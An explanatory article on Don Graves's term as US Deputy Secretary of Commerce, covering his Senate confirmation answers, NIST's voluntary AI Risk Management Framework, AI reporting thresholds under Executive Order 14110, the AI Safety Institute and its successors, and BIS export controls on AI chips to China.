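# Don Graves on AI standards, chip export controls and the CHIPS Act

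## Don Graves, his office and what he told the Senate in 2021

Donet "Don" Graves Jr. (born 1970) is an American lawyer and economic-policy official who served as US Deputy Secretary of Commerce from May 2021 to January 2025. He was the department's second-ranking official, serving throughout his term under Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former governor of Rhode Island. He came to the department from small-business lending and urban recovery rather than technology or national security. During his term, the Department of Commerce published voluntary guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), restricted exports of advanced chips to China, subsidised chip factories at home and opened an institute to test AI systems. Graves's own statements on AI are few, and most are prepared speeches.

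### Career

Graves first worked at the Treasury as a policy adviser in 1999 and 2000. He then spent five years at the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, before practising law. He told the Senate Commerce Committee in a questionnaire that he worked at the Treasury again from 2010 to 2014, as deputy assistant secretary for small business, community development and housing. According to his official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Don Graves*, he oversaw a $4 billion fund for small-business lending there and a $1.5 billion credit programme run through the states. He was also executive director of President Obama's Council on Jobs and Competitiveness, a panel of outside advisers, and led the federal effort to help Detroit recover from bankruptcy.

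He went on to direct domestic and economic policy for Vice President Joe Biden and to lead Biden's cancer-research initiative. He then joined KeyBank, a Cleveland bank, where he headed corporate responsibility and oversaw a $16.5 billion plan for lending and investment in communities. He left in September 2020 and was counselor to Biden during that year's presidential campaign. Most of these jobs involved getting capital to places and people that ordinary finance served badly. Of the concerns he later raised with senators, this was the most recognisably his own.

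Since leaving government, Graves has founded an advisory firm, Highland Creek Advisors, and accounts of his record have grown more generous. The firm's page, *Don Graves*, says he "helped lead the design and implementation" of four large spending laws, including the American Rescue Plan, which Congress had passed two months before he took office. It puts the Commerce budget at $11 billion, while the National Fair Housing Alliance's 2026 speaker biography, also titled *Don Graves*, puts it at $160 billion. The biography also says he "authored" the department's first national security strategy, *The Decisive Decade*. Such pages are better evidence of what Graves wants credit for than of who did the work.

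### What a deputy secretary can decide

Graves described the post to senators as that of a chief operating officer who manages the department's bureaus from day to day, serves as the Secretary's principal deputy on all matters, and does whatever else the Secretary assigns. The standing order on the office, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Deputy Secretary of Commerce* (2011), defines the role more narrowly. The deputy handles day-to-day management only "as may be specified by the Secretary", and may give policy direction only to parts of the department that do not already answer to another senior officer. The order delegates outright only one piece of the Secretary's authority, a seat on two loan-guarantee boards that Congress set up in 1999 for steel and for oil and gas companies.

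That exception takes in nearly everything of interest here. Under the department's founding order on its own structure, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Mission and Organization of the Department of Commerce* (2012), the law places the department's powers in the Secretary personally, and the Secretary passes them directly to the heads of the main bureaus. Three of those bureaus matter for AI and chips, and each has its own Senate-confirmed chief:

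- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does measurement science and helps to develop technical standards. It has no power to regulate companies. Its director is also an under secretary of commerce.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under another under secretary, writes and enforces export controls. It keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which nobody may export specified US goods or technology without a licence.
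- The Economic Development Administration (EDA), under an assistant secretary, gives grants to regional economies.

A new export rule could therefore go from the under secretary at BIS to Raimondo without Graves's approval. Other decisions were made outside the department. The president set many of its AI tasks by executive order, Congress decided its funding, and several agencies together reviewed proposed changes to the Entity List. Graves was left with management and whatever influence a Secretary's closest deputy has in meetings. That influence may have been large. Georgetown University's *Don Graves*, written for a fellowship he held there in spring 2025, describes him as "leading on issues including national security, industrial strategy" and regional development, and Raimondo was free to assign him such work. But such influence leaves few records, and the formal orders don't show how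 much he had. He held the Secretary's full powers for only about two hours, on 20 January 2025, after Raimondo resigned and before an acting successor took over.

Graves's speeches, interviews and answers to senators show what he was prepared to argue in public, even where staff wrote the words. His signature on a strategy or a foreword shows that he endorsed it, but not that he thought of it. A BIS rule, a NIST framework or a grant to a chip company shows what the department did under Raimondo. It is evidence of Graves's opinion only where he separately defended it, and his title alone does not justify giving him credit or blame for it.

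### The hearing and the vote

Graves appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 March 2021, at the end of a dispute over the nomination of Raimondo, his future superior. Republicans had wanted her to promise that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, would stay on the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Fact Sheet* (2021), a Republican document, urged the Senate not to vote on her until she did so and also committed to a BIS chief with expertise on the Chinese Communist Party. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas placed a hold on her nomination over the same issue. The Senate confirmed her by 84 votes to 15, as Inside U.S. Trade reported in *Senate confirms Raimondo as Commerce secretary*.

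In his opening statement, *Testimony of Don Graves*, Graves (2021) spoke of inclusive economic opportunity, the pandemic, and ancestors who had been enslaved and later ran a horse-and-buggy taxi business on the site where the Commerce headquarters now stands. He promised to protect "our critical infrastructure and our national security" and to let data and science guide his decisions. He did not mention AI, semiconductors or export controls. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, did not press him on them either. Her exchanges with him in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chair Cantwell Questions Deputy DOC Nominee on Safely Rebuilding the Tourism Economy* concern tourism, the census and fisheries.

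The Senate Commerce Committee had asked Graves to list his publications and relevant speeches, and nothing on the list is about AI, chips or export controls. (One 2014 talk has "AI3" in its title, but its subject was impact investing.) He had testified to Congress twice before the 2021 hearing, in 2008 on diversity in financial services and in 2011 on small-business legislation. No known testimony by him after that hearing is about AI or export controls.

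The nomination was uncontroversial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) wrote in support, citing his dealings with business, and a coalition of consumer and civil rights groups did the same a week later (NCRC, *Consumer, community and civil rights groups urge confirmation of Don Graves*, 2021). The Senate confirmed him on 13 May by 89 votes to 7 (Senate Democrats, *Roll call vote*, 2021). ProPublica's *Senate Vote 191* shows that 41 Republicans voted in favour and that all seven opponents were Republicans. Graves had expressed hardly any views on technology in public, so the margin is not evidence that senators approved of them.

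### The written answers

Graves did express some views in writing. He first dealt with AI, chips and China in his replies to the further questions that senators may send a nominee after a hearing. His answers to Republicans are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021) for the minority, and his answers to Democrats are in the committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021) for the majority.

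Written answers from nominees deserve some suspicion. A nominee wants to be confirmed without limiting the administration's options, and "if confirmed, I will support" commits him to very little. Cruz sent Graves dozens of questions about the old Jobs Council report, and Graves answered 45 of them with the same short paragraph, saying that the recommendations were the members' and not necessarily his. Departmental staff also helped write this kind of answer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Governor Gina Raimondo* still contains a drafting note about "input" from departmental offices. Senators reused text too, and Mike Lee of Utah asked Graves about his record "as governor", an office Graves never held.

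Graves was more direct about a government-owned 5G network than about almost anything else in the two documents. Lee asked whether he would oppose one, as Raimondo had promised to do. Graves said he could commit to that, arguing that private companies had built the networks that made the United States a leader in wireless technology. He also told Cruz that he personally did not support nationalising 5G.

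Cruz asked Graves whether Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, should remain on the Entity List. Rick Scott of Florida asked him to confirm that he intended to keep DJI, a Chinese drone maker, on it as well. Graves told both senators that he currently had "no reason to believe" the listed companies should not be there and that he looked forward to a briefing. This left open a later removal, though he did not have the authority to rule one out. He was firmer about the danger, calling equipment from "untrusted vendors like Huawei" a threat to the United States and its allies. He also told Cruz that he would support Raimondo's review of how BIS could use its powers to protect human rights, including by listing companies involved in abuses.

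The strongest passage in either document is in the reply to Scott, where Graves wrote that technology was a central domain of strategic competition with China. He believed China aimed to undercut America's technological advantage and displace the United States as the world leader in advanced research and in "the industries of the future". He called the consequences of letting that happen "simply unacceptable" and said this was the "bottom-line perspective" he would bring to the job.

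Raimondo had already given Cruz this passage, almost word for word, in her own answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, although it reads like Graves's personal creed. The "no reason to believe" sentence was hers as well; a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral had reported it as her position on Huawei. The two texts differ because of rank. Raimondo wrote that as Secretary she would "not hesitate" to encourage the use of the Entity List, while Graves wrote that he would "support the Secretary's efforts" to do so. Graves may still have meant what he wrote, and it is fair to hold him to it because he put his name to it. But the passage shows only that he accepted the administration's agreed line on China, not whether he had reached it by himself.

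Graves was more specific about chips. Several senators asked about what they called the CHIPS Act, by which they meant a programme that Congress had authorised in the defence act for fiscal 2021. It allowed Commerce to give grants for chip factories but supplied no money for them, so Graves twice included the words "if fully funded" in his reply to Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The CHIPS and Science Act provided the money in 2022.

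Jacky Rosen of Nevada raised the cost problem that the grants were meant to address. One consultancy estimated that a chip factory (a "fab") was almost 30% more expensive to build in the United States than overseas. She asked how Graves would ensure the law was properly implemented, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that this would be "one of the highest priorities for me". This answer, too, was conditional on his confirmation, but he was ranking his own priorities, and the task was clearly part of a chief operating officer's work.

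Graves told Blackburn that the targets were to regain the country's lead in semiconductor technology and research and to raise its share of the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's processing. For manufacturing capacity as a whole, the aim was only to keep the existing 12% of the world total. Grants would go to new factories at the leading edge, which he identified as the 7- and 5-nanometre generations, and to makers of memory chips and older designs. Commerce would work with the Defense Department to set up a research centre for the next generation of production technology. These were the purposes of an existing law, and Graves was explaining them more than arguing for them. The subsidies were meant to stop a decline and win back the top of the market, not to move most chipmaking to the United States.

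Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona asked Graves for a firmer commitment, to a grant process that ignored politics and where a project was located. He committed to "running a process" that followed the requirements of the 2021 defence act and served the same industrial goals. He did not say that the process would ignore politics or location, though his answer can be read as a promise to award money on merit, and he may have meant it that way.

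Jerry Moran of Kansas was concerned about location. He wrote that, by some accounts, 90% of growth in the American innovation sector was happening in five metropolitan areas, all on the coasts. He asked whether Graves found the trend troubling and how he would use the EDA to spread innovation more widely. Graves neither accepted nor disputed the figure, and he did not say whether such clustering is bad. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had spent his career "fighting to get funding for distressed communities", and assured it that the EDA's staff would go on helping communities across the country "and not a handful of locations". His time at the Treasury, in Detroit and at KeyBank supports the claim about his career. But helping distressed places and spreading high technology are separate aims, and a town may need help without being a plausible site for high technology. The department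 ran into that difficulty when it later chose its regional Tech Hubs.

Graves received only one question on AI. Blackburn observed that the technology brought challenges as well as benefits, and asked how he would work with companies and experts on AI standards. Graves answered that he would support and strengthen NIST's work in three areas: engaging researchers so that standards had a sound scientific basis, helping public and private bodies learn how standard-setting works and take part in it, and, "most importantly", leading the development of technical standards for "trustworthy AI". Unlike the China passage, this answer was not Raimondo's text. Blackburn had asked her a slightly different question, about the AI framework that Congress had told NIST to produce, and Raimondo had replied in one sentence that she would support, prioritise and expand that work.

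His reply emphasized American leadership. He named no particular danger from AI and proposed nothing that would bind companies. Elsewhere in the same document, he listed stronger US engagement in standards for emerging technologies among the department's tools for outcompeting China, so he wanted standards to serve that competition as well as safety.

Graves explained how voluntary standards might reduce risk in what he told Moran about cybersecurity. He wrote that organisations must manage their risks across the whole enterprise rather than one at a time, using practical standards and guidelines. He said he would help NIST identify the most useful tools and would work "to spread the word" so that more organisations put them into practice, and with greater urgency.

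## Managing AI risk through voluntary standards and testing

Once in office, Graves applied the same reasoning to AI in two prepared speeches. He gave the first on 27 April 2022 (NIST, *Symposium Focuses on AI and the Economy*, 2022), at an online event that Commerce and NIST held with Stanford University and FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies new technology in finance. In *Remarks by U.S. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, he called for a "holistic, actionable, and widely accepted approach" to the risks of AI products before, during and after their release. He proposed no law, so he would have to persuade people to accept it. To follow this approach, a company would have to check a product before launch and keep watching how it behaves once people use it.

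In the speech, Graves focused on the danger that AI would treat people unfairly. He pointed his audience to a panel on bias in the models that lenders use for consumer credit, and to another on medical imaging that could harm people of colour. He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control, which were central to his department's work on AI two years later. He spoke seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and credit was a natural place for him to start because he had spent years working on community lending.

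Graves also welcomed the National AI Advisory Committee, a 27-member panel from business, universities and non-profits that was to meet for the first time the following week. Congress provided for it in 2020 to advise the president on competitiveness, science and the workforce. Hoffman (2022), in *Commerce Department Names National AI Advisory Panel Members; Don Graves Quoted*, quotes him saying its advice would supply "building blocks for U.S. AI policy for decades to come". The same phrase is in the symposium speech, so staff had probably prepared it.

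The second speech marked the launch of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems, on 26 January 2023. Graves (2023), in *Remarks by Hon. Don Graves, Deputy Secretary, US Department of Commerce*, warned that the framework's "true value will depend upon its actual use" and on whether it changed the way organisations worked. He spent much of the speech on questions that he said only the audience and others like them could answer. These included whether the framework was clear and complete enough to improve how organisations manage risk, how readily smaller companies could use it, whether senior executives would use it as well as technical staff and suppliers, and whether it would help companies that wanted to do business in the EU and elsewhere. He said the "key question" was whether it would lead to more trustworthy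 AI, and he backed NIST's pledge to develop ways of measuring that.

Graves's most useful contribution on AI, whoever drafted it, was to tell his audience how to find out whether the document he was launching had merit. Officials launching a document usually describe its merits instead.

### The framework applied to a loan model

NIST divided risk management into four functions. *Govern* means settling who is responsible for an AI system and under what rules. *Map* means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing for those risks and tracking them, and *manage* means deciding what to do about them, in order of importance. Governing continues throughout, and an organisation repeats the other three as the system and its surroundings change.

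Suppose a bank wants a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan. Under "govern", the bank names an executive who answers for the model and decides who may switch it off. Under "map", its staff notice that their data cover only past borrowers, so the model has learned little about the kinds of applicant the bank used to refuse. They also see that an applicant's ZIP code could stand in for race.

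Under "measure", they find that the model approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. They build a second version that doesn't use the ZIP code. It approves 58 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.86, but the share of borrowers who default rises from 4% to 4.2%, or 20 more defaults in every 10,000 loans. Under "manage", the bank has to choose between the two versions. It might adopt the second, send borderline refusals to a loan officer, and repeat the test every three months in case the pattern shifts.

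NIST's framework sets no minimum ratio and leaves each user to decide how much risk to tolerate. Another bank could go through all four functions, keep the first version, and still truthfully say that it had used the framework. In lending, federal law limits that choice by forbidding racial discrimination in credit and requiring lenders to explain refusals, but where no such law exists, the company decides.

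### What Biden asked of Commerce

President Biden gave the department much more to do on 30 October 2023, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Much of this work was still voluntary for industry. NIST had 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm.

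The order also made some reporting compulsory. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, and told Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests.

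Until Commerce worked out a better definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The reporting duty gave Commerce no power to block a release and set no standard that a model had to meet.

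The US Department of Commerce carried out much of this programme. In its own review, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), it reported that companies had disclosed their test results, training plans and computing clusters, and that it had proposed a rule to make such reports quarterly. It had also set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to test advanced models, along with a consortium of about 280 members. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and examined new models from both before release. In November 2024, Commerce and the State Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco.

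Other people led this work. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist who had directed the writing of the AI RMF, became the institute's chief technology officer. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had helped shape the order, as its director. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, later took charge of testing advanced models, and Mark Latonero took charge of international work, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was their superior.

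Both announcements quote Raimondo, Locascio and White House officials, but not Graves. The one-year review quotes only Raimondo. There are no known direct remarks by Graves on the order or the institute. The introduction to the department's 2024 national security strategy mentions the institute, but in the department's voice. Graves may have helped with budgets and hiring, as a chief operating officer would. His two speeches came before the order and do not show what he thought of compulsory reporting.

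### The case for asking rather than ordering

Voluntary standards are quick to develop. Graves said that NIST took 15 months to produce the AI RMF, and Raimondo was appointing the institute's leaders within months of the order. Neither step required Congress to pass a law regulating AI companies. NIST can also revise its guidance when the technology changes, while a statute may lock in a definition that soon becomes outdated.

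The stronger argument for voluntary testing is that the companies building advanced models have much of the expertise on them, as well as the unreleased models themselves. A company that trusts the testers can give them early access and explain what it has seen, while one that fears a penalty has reason to hand over only what the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI submitted models for testing although no law forced them to, which is good evidence that cooperation is possible. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, still favoured voluntary testing in 2025, though its members would bear the cost of mandatory testing.

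The obvious objection is that nobody has to comply. A company racing its competitors can ignore the framework, refuse a test, or release a model after a bad result. Careful companies are also the most likely to volunteer, so the scheme may miss the companies that most need it.

The Biden administration replied that voluntary measures would come first and obligations would follow. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the companies' safety promises as "an important bridge to government action". The Federal Register text shows how the AI RMF might have become binding. The Department of Homeland Security was to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water, and White House officials were then to coordinate steps to make all or part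 of those guidelines mandatory. That answers the objection only if a later government completes the process. Graves called the framework voluntary and did not suggest in either speech that it should become mandatory.

### What is known about use

*Investing in American Competitiveness* (2025), the US Department of Commerce's account of the Biden years, describes NIST's AI guidelines as "widely adopted by industry". It gives no figures and does not define adoption, which could mean anything from reading the guidelines to cancelling a product because of them. The consortium's membership of 280 does not show wide adoption either, since an organisation can join a research group without changing how it builds or buys AI.

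Graves's questions therefore have only partial answers. Nine months after the framework's launch, Biden asked NIST in his order for a companion on generative AI, so the original was incomplete in its coverage of the systems then spreading fastest. No public figures reliably show how many smaller companies and senior executives use the framework or what stops the rest. CIO Dive expected businesses to look to NIST for guidance as they adopted AI, which is evidence of demand for guidance but does not show whether businesses follow it, as Graves had asked.

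American officials built a network of institutes to work towards compatible tests, but the EU chose binding law. Its AI Act imposes requirements on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The AI RMF may help a company prepare for such rules, but following it does not satisfy legal requirements in Europe.

No public evidence shows that organisations using the framework produce more trustworthy AI than those that don't. This is hard to measure because adopters may have been more careful to begin with, and a bank that tests for bias will find more of it than one that doesn't. NIST's recent AI publications include one on the statistical validity of model evaluations and another on the difficulties of monitoring systems after deployment. The agency was still working out how to observe risks after release more than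 four years after Graves asked for attention to them.

### After the order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Commerce had not finalized its reporting rule, and the plan to turn guidelines into obligations lost its authority. The AI RMF did not depend on the order, because Congress had directed NIST to develop it.

In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The old institute, however, had no power to regulate anyone. Like its predecessor, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick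 gave it the new duties of assessing rival countries' AI and resisting "burdensome" foreign rules. His list of duties does not mention bias or fairness, the subject on which Graves had been most specific in 2022.

In 2026 CAISI evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also worked with its British counterpart and agreed to support the testing of AI that federal agencies buy. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence". In October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

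The centre's position is nonetheless weak. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that the centre had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The investigation also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had ceased. Some publication has continued, as NIST lists new guidance on handling incidents during training and a draft on measuring how far AI increases what people can do. But when test results aren't published, a company's customers can't act on them.

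The 10^26 threshold also became outdated quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had defended such limits as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve closer tests, provided that regulators updated them and used other measures as well. Biden's order did require Commerce to revise the threshold regularly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models included some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had produced much of the progress that the order's drafters expected to require more computing.

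At its original threshold, the reporting duty would not have covered most of those models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same lesson and said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 operations since June. The proposal deserves some credit because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. It would also cover considerably more models overall. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Neither threshold would cover the bank's loan model, which needs a tiny fraction of that computing but can still treat people unfairly, so it needs the kind of review Graves was promoting wherever the threshold is set.

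The Trump administration has returned to relying on promises from the largest AI developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

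The companies added deadlines in December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The controls are meant, among other things, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

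These commitments are more concrete than the AI RMF because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. They also give company boards a role in checking compliance, whereas Graves's questions in 2023 extended only to senior executives. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and Stan notes that the signatories have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

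## Export controls on AI chips and other technology for China

Unlike NIST, whose guidance is voluntary, BIS can forbid companies to make a sale. Graves defended that power most fully in March 2024, before exporters and officials at the bureau's Update Conference. In his prepared text, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the BIS Update*, he warned that China would do "everything in its power to out-innovate us and to circumvent our regulations". He said "the job will never be done" because technology keeps changing, so BIS would have to keep revising its rules. It would also have to enforce them more strictly, and he pointed to the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which Commerce and the Justice Department had set up in February 2023 to investigate and prosecute illegal exports of sensitive technology. BIS would also need allies such as Japan and South Korea, whose export-control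 officials had met their American counterparts in Tokyo the month before.

In the speech, Graves listed AI, quantum science and biotechnology among the technologies that adversaries could turn against the United States. He did not discuss AI chips or the limits that BIS had placed on them in October 2022 and tightened a year later. He gave far more detail on Russia, including the 39 partner countries that had aligned their controls after the invasion of Ukraine. He had also focused on Russia in January 2023, less than four months after the first chip rules, when he told technology companies in *An American Industrial Strategy for U.S. Tech Leadership* that Russia was taking chips out of dishwashers and breast pumps to repair its weapons. He used Russia as proof that controls work, but it is a weak guide to China, which has a large chip industry of its own and had not recently started a war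 that united America's allies.

Graves was more specific about limits in September 2024, when he spoke on quantum technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Seeking to Strike 'Balance' With Quantum Export Controls, Official Says* (2024), he said the government understood where it could use "choke points", and wanted to "pick and choose" the technologies where controls would have the most effect. He said he would not compromise on national security, but that economic security was part of it. Graves therefore favoured narrow controls that BIS would revise often, and worried about their cost to American business.

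### The department's security strategy

Graves promised a department-wide security strategy "in the coming weeks" in a speech to the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*). Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce to Unveil National Security Strategy Soon, Graves Says* dates the promise to 9 January 2024. The department published *The Decisive Decade* on 16 December, eleven months later and five weeks before the administration left office. Graves presented it that day at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The event announcement, CNAS's *Virtual Event* (2024), listed export controls, chips and AI as topics for discussion.

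Miller (2025), in *Despite looming transition, Commerce seeks wider role in US tech, AI strategy*, reports that many had asked Graves why the strategy came out just as the Commerce Department was about to change hands. He replied at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas that it gave future administrations and career staff "the roadmap". That was a fair answer for career staff, but the new political leaders had no obligation to follow the strategy.

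Graves's signed foreword is the best evidence of his own work in this field. He wrote that he led the Critical Emerging Technology Threats group, whose members came from several bureaus. The group received regular intelligence briefings and developed a common approach to AI, biotechnology, clean energy and quantum science. He also wrote that he "spearheaded" a reorganisation of the department's intelligence office so that it could serve every bureau. Both tasks are the work of a chief operating officer. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported in a fact sheet on its security record that it now checked all foreign parties to export licence applications against intelligence, and had previously done so for fewer than 5% of licences. The department did not say whether Graves's reorganisation had caused this change.

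The strategy's first pillar concerns critical and emerging technologies. In it, Commerce argued that a lead in these technologies reinforces itself, because the leader also shapes later norms and markets. It therefore said the United States should "run faster", through research, factories and standards, and also "slow down" adversaries who would use American technology against it. For the second aim, it wrote that delaying an adversary's military modernisation and raising its cost "will often be the realistic measures of success".

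It also conceded to its critics that acting alone may hurt American companies without improving security where China can buy the same thing elsewhere, and that selling China less advanced technology could in some cases weaken China's efforts to make its own. The pillar's footnotes cite Graves's speeches on the decline of American chipmaking and on working with allies, but for export controls they cite President Biden's national security adviser, Raimondo and the head of BIS instead.

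### How the chip rules work

BIS controls exports mainly by requiring licences, which it can refuse. Its Commerce Control List describes products by their technical characteristics, and a chip that meets the description needs a licence for the destinations BIS restricts. The Entity List, which senators asked Graves about in 2021, restricts exports to named customers. BIS can also claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, so its rules cover chips that a factory in Taiwan makes for Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips.

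BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992.

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, cut its link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China as the A800. Nvidia made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. A slower link hinders training, which spreads the work over many chips, but engineers can partly compensate with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its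 language model.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and restricted every data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to cover weaker chips that a buyer might combine. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The A800 had the same score as the A100, so the new rule covered it immediately.

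Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a performance score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
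| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 a faster link than the A100's. BIS also did not count how quickly a chip reads its own memory, which often limits how fast it can run a finished model. Nvidia optimised the H20 for running finished models, so the chip was more valuable to a Chinese company than its score indicated. Graves's point about constant revision describes this sequence well, although he never discussed it in his speeches. But publishing a threshold also lets chip designers aim for just below it.

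BIS tightened its controls further in the administration's last weeks. In December 2024 it restricted more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, and it added 140 companies to the Entity List (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, meant to stop China from obtaining chips and computing power through other countries. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely. Most other countries faced licensing requirements and a cap on the total computing power they could import, and BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and North Korea.

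### The dispute over the controls

The case for the controls rests on AI companies' need for computing power, both to train models and to run them. Advanced chips are easier to control than ideas or software because they are physical goods that officials can count, and only a few companies can make them. The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, adds that China's armed forces are trying to build AI into their weapons and command systems. It argues that sellers can't rely on a customer's promise of civilian use, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" obliges nominally civilian companies to hand over technology.

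In Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentator argues that controls on chips alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is probably right, but supporters need not show that the controls will stop China for good, because a two-year delay would still pass the department's own test.

Critics object first to the cost for American companies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the controls will "cripple" American makers of chipmaking equipment, and quotes a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found significant costs for the firms producing the protected technologies, which pay for research out of their sales. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting sales through other countries, according to the Congressional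 Research Service. The head of BIS under Biden replied at CSIS that the controls affected only "the highest end of tech" and that plenty of trade continued. That reply is stronger for Nvidia than for the toolmakers. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it does not sell to China, but only a handful of companies buy the most advanced chipmaking tools.

Another objection is that the controls push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, the hosts compare the successive rules to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which lets China replace each piece before it loses the next. This challenges Graves's view that repeated revision was the key to success. Supporters answer that China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the controls. The plan shows that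 China already wanted independence, but not that Chinese companies would have bought inferior domestic chips while they could still get Nvidia's. The critics are probably right that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers.

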